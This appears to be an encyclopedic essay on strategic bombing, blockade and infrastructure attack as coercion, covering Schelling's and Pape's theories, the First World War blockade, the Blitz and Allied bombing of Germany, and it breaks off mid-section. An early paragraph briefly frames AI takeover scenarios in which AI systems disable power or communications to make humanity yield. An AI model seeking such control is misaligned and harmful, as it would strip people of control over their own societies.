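# Strategic bombing and infrastructure attack as means of making societies submit

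## Coercion by attack: the ideas and the test of success

Strategic bombing is air attack on a country's cities, industry and government rather than on its troops at the front. Infrastructure attack is a broader term for disabling the systems that civilians and the military depend on, such as electricity, fuel, water and transport, by bombing, naval blockade or cyberattack. States have used both for over a century, from the blockade of Germany that began in 1914 to the strikes on Ukraine's power grid and on Iran in the 2020s. Sometimes the attacker aims only to weaken an army, but often it hopes to make the other side give in without having to defeat it.

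People have long argued about when destroying what a society depends on makes it give in. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as giving in, and how to tell afterwards why a society did so. The same question arises in scenarios of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, when the AI disables power or communications and people then yield. These scenarios also raise the prior question of whether the AI would need anyone to yield at all.

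### Taking and hurting

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force, in his usage, takes or destroys what the attacker wants without needing the opponent's consent, so it depends only on who is stronger. Coercion uses threats or limited force to make an opponent choose to concede while it could still resist, so it depends on what the opponent values and fears. The opponent must also believe an assurance that the pain will stop if it complies, because someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply.

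Schelling illustrates the difference between brute force and coercion with an arrest. A policeman can disable a man with a blow, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman uses a hold that hurts until he does. Brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. If the attacker wants factories to run, taxes to come in or an army to go home, somebody on the other side has to act.

The same violence can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose and on whom it affects. If the Germans at Verdun in 1916 were trying to wear down the French infantry as a military obstacle, that was brute force. If they meant to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would ask for terms, it was coercion. A bomb gave a Londoner in 1940 a reason to flee, but for Churchill's government the raids were, as Schelling puts it, a cause of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport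 and kept people from work. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, notes that the word "coercion" reminds many officers of blackmail, and that few of them regard killing and dying as a form of communication.

Compellence is coercion that demands a change of behaviour, whereas deterrence demands that the target not act. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape, who uses "coercion" for what Schelling calls "compellence", argues that compellence is harder than deterrence because the target is usually defending something it already holds and values more than the attacker does, and because the attacker has to make the first hostile move. The statistical evidence for this is weak. Pape cites a study by Walter Petersen in which 24 percent of compellent threats succeeded, compared with 63 percent of deterrent ones, but the gap disappeared once Petersen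 allowed for what each side expected a war to cost. Pape also doubts that the two samples are comparable.

### Ways of applying pressure

Punishment is coercion by hurting civilians or the economy until resisting is worse than conceding. The attacker may burn residential districts or, less directly, cut off water, heat and food. Denial is coercion by convincing the opponent that its military strategy will fail, so that it has nothing to gain from further fighting. Destroying military equipment does not by itself achieve this. Pape observes that Germany's loss of its surface fleet in the Second World War had little effect on the outcome because German strategy did not depend on moving resources overseas.

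Gradual escalation, which Pape calls "risk", threatens the same things as punishment but destroys them slowly, with pauses, so that the target always has more to lose and some time to reconsider. It follows Schelling's reasoning that people yield to the violence they expect, and that an attacker who has already destroyed everything has nothing left to threaten. Pape objects that conventional bombing works so slowly that the attacker rarely runs out of things to threaten, and that targets tend to read restraint as a sign that the attacker is constrained by its own domestic politics.

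Decapitation means killing, capturing or cutting off leaders so that the state collapses or changes course.

Attacks on electricity are hard to classify by target because a single blackout can leave civilians cold, stop an arms factory and cut a ruler's link to his generals. Pape therefore prefers to sort campaigns first by their mechanism, the route by which the attacker expects damage to lead to a political decision, and only secondarily by what the bombs hit. This approach is useful because an attacker has no strategy without an explanation of who would decide differently after a blackout, and why.

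### Pape's decision rule

Pape puts the target's choice into one line:

R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

R is the value of resisting. B is the benefit at stake, which is what the target would lose by conceding. In most serious disputes this is territory. p(B) is the probability that the target will secure this benefit by fighting on. C is the cost of fighting on, in lives, property and hardship, and p(C) is the probability of suffering it. The target concedes when R falls below zero.

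Punishment is meant to raise C, denial to lower p(B), and gradual escalation to act on p(C), which depends on whether the target believes the threat. As Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment*, persuading others that one would fight takes projecting intentions as well as having a military capability. Decapitation fits the formula badly because it changes who does the calculation or stops the answer from reaching anyone.

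Invented numbers can illustrate the rule. Suppose a government values a disputed province at 100 and gives itself an even chance of keeping it. Fighting on would bring losses (C) of 30, which it considers 90 percent likely. Then R = 100 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.9 = 23, and the government resists. If the attacker bombs the cities harder and raises C to 45, R drops to 9.5, and the government still resists. If the attacker instead leaves C at 30 and attacks the army's supplies until the chance of keeping the province falls to 0.2, R becomes 20 − 27 = −7, and the government concedes. Gradual escalation can lower R the least in this example, since even making the original losses of 30 certain only reduces it from 23 to 20.

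Other invented numbers would give the opposite result. If C rises to 60, R is −4 and punishment succeeds. If the province is worth only 50 and everything else is as it was at the start, R is −2 and the original level of bombing is enough. Showing that denial beats punishment therefore requires evidence of how far real attackers can change C and p(B), which the formula does not provide.

Pape's reasons for thinking C is hard to change are mostly about modern states. Conventional bombs and blockades rarely kill more than a small share of a population, though he had no full count of civilian deaths and reasoned from battle deaths, which are a weak substitute. Governments evacuate people, ration goods and find replacements. Economies decline gradually rather than collapsing suddenly at some threshold. Hardship does not readily lead to revolt either, because light bombing makes people angry at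 the attacker and heavy bombing leaves them busy staying alive. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which can threaten more harm than any state could bear. He also tested the theory against forty cases of coercive air power, and that test has drawn criticism.

The formula leaves out the harm that surrender itself may bring, which Pape describes in words. Rulers may expect a war crimes trial or the destruction of their class, and a people may expect genocide. In the example, a state with no hope of keeping the province has p(B) = 0 and R = −27. If it expects surrender to bring harm worth 40 beyond the loss of the province, it will still fight on. Pape also expects governments to hold out longer than their societies want, because admitting defeat threatens the people in office first.

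### Submission, endurance and incapacitation

Submission means that a government or people decides to accept the attacker's demands. Italy submitted in September 1943, when the Allies held only a tiny part of its mainland. Endurance means carrying on, however badly, as Britain did in 1940. Incapacitation means that the target can no longer organise resistance, whatever it decides. By early May 1945 the German government could no longer organise a concerted defence, although some of its units were still in the field.

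Pape counts coercion as successful only if the target submits. It has failed if the attacker gives up before the target concedes, if the attacks continue and the target does not comply, or if the attacker imposes its terms only after complete victory. On this test the bombing of Germany failed as coercion even though the Allies won the war, because coercion is meant to get the result without all the losses of complete victory. For the same reason, Pape grades successes by their timing and gives little credit to a surrender that comes just before defeat, as most successes do. He sums up his findings in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) by saying that even successful coercion usually takes nearly as long and involves nearly as much loss as fighting to a finish.

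Mendes (2019) reasonably asks whether this leaves any difference between coercion by force and war, and remarks that even Pape's critics take his premise about defenceless enemies for granted. Pape concedes that the line is blurred for denial, since the best way to convince an enemy that it will lose is to be able to beat it.

Incapacitating the target can also hinder its submission, because a surrender requires someone with the authority to order it and a way to pass the order on. Pape raises this problem for nuclear bombardment, which might destroy the target country's entire government and leave nobody able to end the war. An attacker who kills ministers and cuts the government's telephone lines while demanding surrender could face the same problem on a smaller scale. An attacker who only wants to remove an obstacle avoids this problem because it does not need the target to surrender.

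Physical damage is a poor guide to which of these conditions a society is in. Air forces tend to measure how many flights it takes to cripple a target. Pape insists on separating this from whether crippling the target achieved anything politically. Photographs of burnt-out power stations can confirm that the bombs hit without showing whether any minister changed his mind.

### Why a surrender is hard to explain

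Bombing usually coincides with a blockade, a ground offensive, the loss of an ally or some mixture of these, and the effects combine. The invented government described earlier started with R at 23. Heavier bombing alone lowered R to 9.5. Defeats at the front that cut its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, with no extra bombing, would lower R to 3. The government would resist in either case, but the two together would lower R to −10.5, and it would concede. Neither the bombing nor the defeats would have caused the surrender alone, and an honest historian could argue persuasively that either was the cause.

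The order of events can also mislead. *Denial vs. Punishment* (Nakao, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a war in which two sides each begin with two military units and choose in every round to attack the enemy's forces, hurt the enemy's society or surrender. While they are evenly matched, both attack forces. Once one side has almost no units left, the other switches to punishment, hurting its society to end the war sooner. Surrender then comes soon after the bombing of cities, but the earlier fighting has largely settled who wins, and punishment mainly affects how long the war lasts. The model is not a finding about any actual war, but it gives good reason to doubt that whatever came last must have been decisive.

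Researchers also can't simply rely on what the decision-makers say. Pape describes wartime governments censoring bad news, restricting information to officials who believe in the policy, and hiding concessions for fear that an open retreat will invite further demands. He instead matches each change in military pressure with each change in the leaders' willingness to settle, though how well this works depends on the archives. He could divide the last two years of the war with Japan into seven periods, but could divide eight years of the war with North Vietnam into only three.

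The attacker's demands can also change, and attackers often settle for less than they first wanted. Pape treats B as something the attacker cannot alter, because no enemy can persuade a nation to care less about its land, but by his own definition B depends on what the attacker demands. If the invented government learns that it need give up only half of the province, and B falls to 50, then R drops from 23 to −2 with no further bombing. An observer who noticed the surrender but not the smaller demand would credit the air force.

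The most successful threats may be the hardest to find. Schelling argues that violence works best when the attacker threatens it and never has to use it. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, yet violence made the Danes submit. A list of actual bombing campaigns would omit Denmark and lean towards cases in which the threat alone had failed. Pape does count some threats that nobody carried out, but only if they were explicit or the record shows that the target understood them. For instance, he leaves out President Truman's dispatch of B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin crisis because he found no evidence that the Soviets took it as a warning of attack. He admits that excluding the vaguest threats may also exclude many of the weakest, which would make threats against civilians look more effective than they are.

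## Blockade and the first air raids, 1914–1939

Ivan Bloch, a Russian banker, predicted in 1899 that England would run out of food after three months of a European war, and that famine would destroy its people's capacity to resist (cited in Harrison 2023). In the First World War, Britain and Germany each tried to weaken the other by cutting off its food. The blockade of Germany lasted almost five years, and historians still disagree about how much of Germany's hunger it caused and whether hunger contributed much to the surrender.

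### How the blockade closed

Mines, submarines and coastal guns had made it too dangerous for warships to wait outside German ports. From August 1914 the British and French navies instead closed off the North Sea at a distance, in the English Channel and in the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. Within a week the German merchant fleet had disappeared from the oceans, but neutral ships could still carry goods to Germany or to its neighbours.

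At first the Allies roughly followed an unratified agreement of 1909, which divided cargoes into three lists. A navy could seize arms and explosives ("absolute contraband"), even on their way to a neutral port, if it had good reason to think they would reach the enemy. It could seize food and fuel ("conditional contraband") if they were meant for the enemy's forces. Cotton, ores and fertiliser were exempt from seizure. The Allies soon lengthened the contraband lists, and in March 1915, after Germany declared the seas around Britain a war zone, they began stopping all goods to and from Germany.

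According to Kramer (2020), in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, British patrols sent suspect ships to Kirkwall in Orkney, where customs officers examined the cargo and telegraphed the details to London. A committee there decided whether to release the ship, have part of the cargo unloaded or send the case to a prize court. Observers in neutral countries tracked cargoes and gathered intelligence on merchants, banks and insurers, which helped the navy decide which ships to stop.

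Trade through neutral countries was the main gap in the blockade of Germany. In the first year of the war, exports from New York to Germany fell from 90.7 million dollars to 5.8 million, while exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from 20 million to 104 million. The Allies responded by limiting neutral countries to their pre-war level of imports. The Dutch then sold their own food to Germany and ate imported food, until Britain persuaded them to limit these sales too. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg admitted privately that Germany would have lost the war in early 1916 without supplies from the neutrals. The gap closed only after the United States, the neutrals' main supplier, entered the war in April 1917 and cut its exports to them.

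### Rations, harvests and deaths

Official German rations fell to 1,344 calories a day by autumn 1916 and to about 1,100 by the following summer (Broadberry and Vonyó 2025, *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*). Nobody could live on this for long, so people turned to the black market. The 1916 potato crop was less than half the 1913 crop, and city dwellers spent the "turnip winter" of 1916–17 eating swedes.

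Broadberry and Vonyó also estimate how much of the shortage came from lost imports. Before the war Germany imported about 20 percent of its calories and grew the rest. By 1918 imports had fallen by 61 percent and farm output by 40 percent. Lost imports therefore reduced the food supply by 12.2 percent of pre-war consumption (0.20 × 61), and lower farm output reduced it by 32 percent (0.80 × 40), so imports account for 27.6 percent of the decline. The 61 percent covers imports of every kind, and food imports may have fallen further. But even if they had stopped completely, their share would have been only about 38 percent.

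The farms did badly mainly because the army had taken two-thirds of their male workers and many of their horses. Price controls made things worse, since farmers hid their potatoes, fed them to livestock or sold them illegally. In early 1915 the authorities had nine million pigs slaughtered to save grain, but did not foresee that this would also deprive farms of manure.

The calculation understates the blockade's effect in one respect, because it counts a poor harvest as a domestic failure even when the farmer lacked imported fertiliser or fodder. Germany had bought all its saltpetre, a source of nitrogen, from Chile. Chemists largely replaced it by taking nitrogen from the air, and by the end of 1915 factories could meet 70 percent of agriculture's needs, but the munitions industry took nitrates that farmers wanted. Kramer notes, however, that the blockade did not cause all the loss of imports,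 since much of Germany's imported food and fodder had come from Russia, the British Empire and other countries that it was now fighting, which would have stopped selling to it anyway. On this evidence, the blockade was a cause of the hunger, but a smaller one than Germany's management of its war economy.

Estimates of civilian deaths from the blockade range from 424,000, the low end of Cox's range in *The blockade in the first World War*, to 800,000, the high end of Kramer's. In December 1918, the German health office reached a figure of 762,796 by attributing all excess civilian deaths to the blockade. Germany had an interest in presenting itself as a victim at the time. The British official history accepted more than 750,000, according to Cundy's *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919* (2015). Later historians have counted fewer deaths, and some doubt that the blockade caused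 all of those. The totals also depend on the expected peacetime death rate and on how the 1918 influenza deaths are treated. 1914-1918-Online lists 150,000 influenza deaths separately from the German government's 763,000.

Death rates among women reflect civilian conditions more clearly because they exclude battlefield deaths. The German rate rose from 14.3 per thousand in 1913 to 17.6 in 1917, while the rate in England and Wales fell from 12.2 to 11.4. In 1918 the German rate rose by another 4.0, but the rate in England and Wales also rose by 3.2, so influenza probably explains much of that year's increase.

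### Hunger or defeat

On 29 September 1918 the German military leadership, which had realised that the war was lost, left the civilian government to negotiate an armistice. *The British Blockade During World War I* argues that the blockade played a significant part in this, and quotes the historian Eric Osborne, who considered economic pressure Britain's greatest contribution to the Allied cause.

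The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that hunger made Germany give up. Food was at its worst in the winter of 1916–17, when Germany was preparing to widen the war. By 1918 the diet had more calories again, though less fat and protein. The military position, however, had worsened by the autumn, as Germany's spring offensive had failed and the Allies were advancing. Albrecht Philipp, a nationalist member of parliament, told an official inquiry in 1927 that the food position had not justified suddenly giving up. Neither he nor the generals who blamed the collapse on morale at home were neutral. Nationalists liked to claim that Germany could have fought on, and the generals' explanation took the blame off the army.

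A better argument for the blockade is that it contributed to Germany's shortage of fuel. Germany had imported 90 percent of its oil, mostly from the United States. In mid-October 1918 Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army group, warned that if Austria left the alliance and Romanian petrol stopped coming, the air force would be grounded within two months. Kramer thinks that shortages of oil and industrial materials, which the blockade caused only in part, did more to shift the military balance than shortages of food. In Pape's terms, the shortages of oil and materials were denial, because they lowered the army's chance of success, whereas the hunger was punishment.

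The Allies kept the blockade in place after the armistice to stop Germany resuming the war and to hold it to the peace terms. This was closer to pure coercion than anything during the fighting, because they now wanted a signature. They eased the blockade in March 1919 and lifted it in July, after Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June. Hunger doesn't explain much of the decision to sign, because Germany had already imported 346,029 tons of grain, flour and fodder by then, and Allied armies stood on the Rhine, ready to advance if it refused. The people who made the decision were also not the ones going hungry. Working-class families in the cities lived in famine conditions for months while the German army held one and a half million tons of food.

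### The submarine forecast

Germany's own attempt at starvation rested on a forecast precise enough to check. In a memorandum of December 1916, Holtzendorff (1916), the chief of the German admiralty staff, reckoned that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, about 3 million of it neutral. If submarines attacked without warning, they would sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away two-fifths of the neutral ships. After five months the loss would be:

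(5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3) ÷ 10.75 = 0.39

The German admiral Henning von Holtzendorff was certain that Britain could not bear to lose 39 percent of its sea trade and would ask for peace before August 1917. He counted on shortages and also on panic, which he called essential to success. He thought that the British lacked the discipline for rationing, and that American troops and money would make little difference if the United States entered the war.

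The submarine crews sank about as much shipping as he had promised. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* reports that losses averaged 629,862 tons a month in the first four months and 506,069 in the next two. In April Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, warned of certain disaster, but Britain was still fighting in August.

Escorted convoys did much to protect shipping from submarines. A convoy was about as hard to find in the Atlantic as a single ship, and destroyers guarded it. Submarines torpedoed 102 of the 16,693 ships that sailed in convoy. The government also bought more from North America, which shortened each ship's voyages, and cut total imports from 44.3 million tons in 1916 to 37.3 million in 1917. The United States was a patron as well as an ally, since its shipyards replaced lost ships and its lenders paid for supplies.

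On land, officials made farmers plough up pasture, because an acre of grain or potatoes feeds more people than an acre of grazing. The wheat harvest rose from 1.6 million tons in 1917 to 2.4 million in 1918, while beef production fell by a third. Millers stretched wheat with other flours to make "war bread", and national rationing followed in July 1918. Average consumption, adjusted for age and sex, never fell below 3,320 calories a day, compared with 3,442 before the war.

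Herwig also blames a lack of submarines. A 1914 naval study had called for at least 222, but in February 1917 Germany had 111, of which only about 32 were on patrol around Britain and in the Atlantic at any one time. The shortage doesn't explain why Holtzendorff's forecast failed, because the existing boats sank roughly the tonnage he had thought sufficient, though more boats might well have done more harm.

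### Why a "vital" import is seldom vital

The American economist Mancur Olson explained the British escape by substitution, the shift to other goods, other suppliers and other uses when something becomes scarce. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he argued that "the type of use", not the type of good, separates a necessity from a luxury. Bread keeps people alive, but grain also goes into beer and fattens cattle. When grain runs short, a country can give up the beer and some of the beef and keep the bread. The first tons it loses therefore matter much less than the average ton. Holtzendorff overlooked this when he expected British coal mines to fail without Scandinavian wood to prop up their tunnels. The government postponed housebuilding and sent the timber to the mines.

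Substitution requires sacrifices and has limits. A VoxEU column on Olson's work explains that it works best in a rich economy that has many inessential uses to cut and still receives enough of the good to cover the essential ones. Olson cited German oil in 1944 as a case that exceeded those limits. The amount that still gets through is also relevant to later blockades, from the mining of Japan's waters in 1945 to the blockade of Iran in 2026.

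These conditions also help explain why Britain, which grew only 35 percent of its food, ate better than Germany, which grew 80 percent. Britain could still draw on North American grain and credit, and it guaranteed its farmers minimum prices to encourage them to grow more grain. Germany had less to spare because its army had already taken so much. According to the column, attack also makes civilians angry, and angry people accept substitutes they would refuse in peacetime. An attacker who hopes shortages will turn people against their government may therefore make it easier for that government to impose rationing.

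### What theorists made of the air raids

Admiral Tirpitz, who had built the German navy, spoke in late 1914 of setting London on fire from the air, but he expected more from submarines. German airships began bombing Britain in January 1915, and large twin-engined Gotha bombers joined them in 1917. Engelsberg Ideas' *Counting the cost of the 1918-19 pandemic* estimates that the air raids and the German cruisers' shelling of coastal towns in December 1914 killed possibly 1,500 people in Britain. The deadliest raid, on London on 13 June 1917, killed 162 people, 18 of them children at a school in Poplar.

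The raids had large political effects for so few bombs. Crowds attacked shops with German names, newspapers demanded reprisals, and the government brought fighter squadrons home from France. A committee under the South African general Jan Smuts recommended an independent air service, which became the Royal Air Force in April 1918. The raids had moved British policy towards bombing Germany rather than making peace.

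Between the wars, several air theorists reasoned that if a few bombs had caused this much alarm, many would cause collapse. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that fleets of bombers carrying explosives, incendiaries and poison gas would break up a country's social order, and that its people would demand peace before their army had finished mobilising. He assumed that defenders could not stop the bombers and that terrified people could make their government surrender. The war had given him little reason to believe the second assumption. Over four years, hunger had killed hundreds of times as many Germans as German raids had killed Britons, and it is still doubtful whether it influenced the German high command at all.

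Hugh Trenchard commanded the British force that bombed German towns in 1918 and later led the Royal Air Force. He claimed that the "moral effect" of bombing, meaning its effect on morale, outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one, but he had no way to measure either. The figure was convenient for a young service that had done limited physical damage and wanted to stay independent of the army and navy.

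Instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School, which taught American air officers in the 1930s, put less weight on terror. They saw a modern economy as an "industrial web" in which each industry depends on others, and believed that precise attacks on a few key points would bring down the whole. One of their examples was a Pittsburgh factory that made a special spring for propellers. When a flood closed it, the closure delayed aircraft production across the country. Electricity, fuel and railways were obvious targets because almost every other industry needs them.

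The theory's weakness is that it assumes fixed proportions, as if a factory that loses one input must stop. Olson later found the same flaw in target planning. Electricity is the web theorists' best case, since it is hard to store and electric motors can't run on anything else. Even so, a country that loses half its electricity can cut power to its shops and keep its arms factories running, so the attacker has to destroy enough capacity to affect essential uses. The instructors had little information about foreign economies and worked mostly from the American one. When war broke out in 1939, nobody had tested the theory on an enemy that could repair, disperse and ration.

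## Bombing Britain and Germany, 1940–1945

The Netherlands surrendered on 14 May 1940, a few hours after German bombers burned out the centre of Rotterdam. The Dutch army was already close to defeat, though the surrender looked like the collapse Douhet had predicted.

Germany had invaded four days earlier. Its airborne troops failed to take The Hague, the seat of government, but they held the bridges leading into the west of the country, and German tanks crossed them on 13 May. By then the Dutch had almost no aircraft left. The queen and her ministers sailed for London that day, leaving the commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman, to decide when to stop fighting. In Rotterdam, Dutch troops still held the north bank of the river.

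On the morning of 14 May a German general gave the city two hours to surrender. The Dutch colonel in charge asked for a signed copy of the ultimatum, and the general told the German air force to postpone its raid while they negotiated. Most of one group of bombers saw the signal flares and turned back, but a second group of 54 flew on. The raid killed at least 711 people and destroyed about 25,000 homes. When the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht as well, Winkelman surrendered.

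The bombing probably determined when the Dutch surrendered, but not whether they would. In Pape's terms, the ground campaign had already brought the chance of success, p(B), close to zero, and with Utrecht under threat, even one more day of fighting risked great destruction. The threat was credible because Rotterdam was still burning and the Dutch had few means of stopping another raid. Britain, by contrast, had a strong fighter force and was separated from the German army by sea. The day after the surrender, the British government, which had kept its bombers away from German industry, let them attack oil plants and other targets in the Ruhr.

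### The Blitz

In 1937 British planners expected that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists warned the government that three or four million more might suffer panic or nervous breakdowns within six months. The Blitz, the German night bombing of British cities from September 1940 to May 1941, killed about 43,000 civilians. In London it destroyed or damaged more than a million houses and left about one person in six homeless, at least temporarily.

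German commanders disagreed about what the raids should achieve. Hans Jeschonnek, the chief of the air staff, wanted to bomb residential districts to cause mass panic. Hitler reserved this as a last resort and told the air force to attack docks, utilities and factories, although at night many bombs fell on the surrounding streets. On 17 September 1940 he also postponed the invasion of Britain, so the bombing continued without the prospect of an imminent landing.

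The expected mass panic did not occur. Richard Titmuss, in his official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), found that insanity did not increase, suicides fell and recorded drunkenness dropped by more than half. A count in London in November 1940 suggested that about 60 percent of people used no shelter and only 4 percent slept in Underground stations. British aircraft factories delivered about 15,000 planes in 1940 and 20,000 in 1941. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's 1945 summary report (reprinted 1987), Germany generally produced fewer arms than Britain in both years.

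Later historians, notably Angus Calder in *The Myth of the Blitz* (1991), have argued that the official picture of cheerful endurance left out a good deal. Mass-Observation, an organisation that studied everyday life in Britain, recorded open hysteria and terror in Coventry after the raid of 14 November 1940. In March 1941 two nights of bombing damaged almost every house in Clydebank, a shipbuilding town near Glasgow, and most of its people fled. Thousands left Plymouth and Hull every evening to sleep in villages, barns and fields. Officials feared that this "trekking" meant morale was failing, but many trekkers returned to work in the morning.

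German bombing caused real distress in Britain, often worst in smaller cities, where a raid or two could wreck most local services. The distress did not turn into pressure on the government to make peace. Nobody knows how much more the British would have endured, because most German bombers left in the spring of 1941 to prepare for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

British scientists who studied the raids on Hull and Birmingham found no breakdown of morale. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, nevertheless used their work to argue for bombing German homes. In a March 1942 memorandum, he pointed to signs of strain in Hull, where bombs had demolished only a tenth of the houses. He calculated that British bombers could make a third of all Germans homeless, and he thought this would break the people's spirit.

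### Burning cities

The Royal Air Force had turned to German cities partly because it could hit little else. It lost too many aircraft in its early daylight raids on factories, and at night its crews seldom found their targets. A 1941 study of aerial photographs concluded that only a third of the crews that claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the bomber force received orders to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

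Area bombing targeted the built-up city itself. High explosive broke roofs and windows, and incendiaries then set fire to the exposed buildings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found incendiaries four to five times as destructive as high explosive, ton for ton. In the worst raids, many fires merged and sucked in air with the force of a hurricane, and firefighters could do nothing.

Such a firestorm struck Hamburg in the summer of 1943, during raids that destroyed about a third of the city's houses. The survey quoted German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 dead, but *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2020) gives 40,000, which is closer to what most historians now accept. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, told Hitler that more attacks like this might quickly end the war. Yet Hamburg lost the equivalent of only 1.8 months of industrial production.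 Most factories stood on the edges of cities, away from the worst damage, and output usually recovered within weeks. The British went on destroying cities, but no later raid shocked Germany as much.

### Factories, oil and railways

American crews bombed by day, hoping to find the key points of the "industrial web". Cloud, smoke and German defences made precision difficult, and only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precise targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

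The Americans targeted ball bearings because most machines need them and about half of Germany's came from around one town, Schweinfurt. A raid in August 1943 cut production there to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. The Americans lost 36 of the 200 bombers in that raid and 62 of 228 in a second raid in October, then stayed away for four months. The Germans used the pause to disperse the machinery, draw down stocks and redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearing, which was the substitution that Olson later described. The survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

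Attacks on aircraft factories also failed to reduce production. Germany's air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942. But German fighters had to take off to meet the bombers, and from early 1944 long-range American fighters attacked them when they did. By that spring Germany had lost so many planes and experienced pilots that it could no longer defend its airspace effectively.

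The bombers could then return to a target as often as needed. From May 1944 they attacked the plants that made synthetic oil, mostly from coal. Monthly production fell from 316,000 tons to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. The largest plant, at Leuna, had to be bombed repeatedly. Several thousand workers had it partly running again about ten days after the first raid, and they restarted it several times after later ones. Over the following year, 22 attacks with 18,328 tons of bombs held it to an average of 9 percent of capacity.

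Oil plants were too large and complex to disperse quickly, and little could replace aviation fuel. Germany cut pilot training, and its attack in the Ardennes in December 1944 relied on capturing Allied fuel. The following spring, 1,200 tanks massed against the Soviet army on the Vistula could not move for lack of petrol. Bombing caused only part of the shortage, since Soviet troops had also occupied Romania and its oilfields in August 1944.

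The survey considered the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. From September 1944 bombers hit railway yards, bridges and canals across western Germany. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Factories ran short of parts and coal, and some locomotives had no coal to run on. In mid-March Speer warned Hitler that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks.

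Both campaigns worked mainly as denial, but Allied troops overran the front before the full effects reached it. The survey concluded that Germany would have had to stop effective fighting within a few months anyway. This conclusion is counterfactual, as is the survey's later and more disputed one about Japan.

### Measuring the damage

The US government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944, with posts for 300 civilians and 850 military staff. Its teams followed the advancing armies to save records, and found some in barns, a hen house and coffins. They inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, compared production figures with the dates of raids, and questioned thousands of Germans, including Speer and Göring. They could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory. "The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey", in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, describes the staff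 as financiers and professors recruited because they knew nothing about air power. Their inexperience may have protected them from the air force's assumptions, but airmen have long complained about their conclusions.

German arms production tripled under Speer, even as the bombing grew heavier. The survey attributed this to slack in the economy. Many factories worked a single shift, few women had joined the industrial workforce, and civilians were still consuming a lot. Rising output therefore doesn't prove that bombing had no effect, because the factories might have produced even more without it.

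The survey's study of ten cities found that raids before autumn 1944 set production back only moderately and for a few weeks. Its smaller British counterpart, the British Bombing Survey Unit, similarly estimated that area attacks never reduced German production by more than 7 percent, and perhaps by as little as 1 percent as late as 1944, according to figures that Adena and colleagues take from the historian Richard Overy. The unit attributed Germany's economic collapse mainly to the attacks on transport. Solly Zuckerman, who wrote much of its final report, had argued for those attacks during the war, so he was partly judging his own advice.

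Bombing reduced German production and also forced Germany to divert resources to air defense. By 1944 Germany had 12,000 heavy guns and more than 400,000 people in anti-aircraft units, and it had brought home more than half of its front-line fighters. According to a VoxEU column, the bomber offensive cost Britain 12 percent of GDP and the United States 6 percent.

The Allies hardly attacked Germany's power stations. American planners had put electricity near the top of their target list in 1941 but later dropped it, partly because they believed the German grid could make up local losses by switching power from elsewhere. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that they were wrong and that supply had been precarious from the start. German officials had worried in secret meetings that the Allies would notice. The loss of 45 large power stations would have removed almost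 40 percent of generating capacity, which the survey thought would have seriously damaged war production.

Nobody tested that judgement. If each of the 45 stations had needed as many bombs as Leuna, the total would have been about 825,000 tons, more than the Royal Air Force dropped in 1944. Power stations would probably have needed fewer, because the survey considered them fragile and slow to repair. But the survey also found that Germany recovered from other attacks faster than the Allies expected.

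### Depressed but still working

In June and July 1945, interviewers questioned 3,711 civilians in 34 towns in the western occupation zones. Some of the towns had never been bombed, which allowed comparisons. One version of the questionnaire asked about air raids throughout, while the other left them to the end to avoid prompting people. Analysts also read captured letters and the Nazi authorities' reports on morale.

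In the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), 91 percent of respondents named bombing as the hardest part of the war for civilians. In 500 interviews that analysts assessed as a whole, the share of people with low morale rose from 17 percent at the start of the war to 78 percent at the end. The analysts thought the main reason for the decline was military events other than bombing for 44 percent of people, and bombing for 36 percent. They found no one whose morale had permanently risen because of bombing. When people were angry, they tended to turn against the Nazi leaders, who had failed to protect them.

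The Germans interviewed were talking to their American occupiers just after a defeat, and had good reason to say that they had been tired of the war and of Hitler. The comparison between towns is more convincing, since people in unbombed towns had the same reason to say this. Morale was lower in the bombed towns, but the largest difference was between towns with no bombing and those with a little. Morale in the most heavily bombed towns was no lower than in similar towns hit by far fewer bombs. This may be partly because the most demoralised people had left. Even so, the pattern fits poorly with the theory that enough bombing will bring a society to breaking point.

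Low morale had only a modest effect on behaviour. Late in the war, absenteeism rose and productivity fell somewhat, but most people kept working as long as they had the means.

### Bombs, radio and resistance

Seventy-five years later, Adena and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that bombing weakened support for the regime. They collected the records of treason trials of almost 2,000 defendants before the People's Court in 1943 and 1944. The defendants' offences ranged from defeatist remarks to plots to kill Hitler. For each case, they recorded when and where the resistance began and matched this with the tonnage of bombs dropped on 936 towns and cities.

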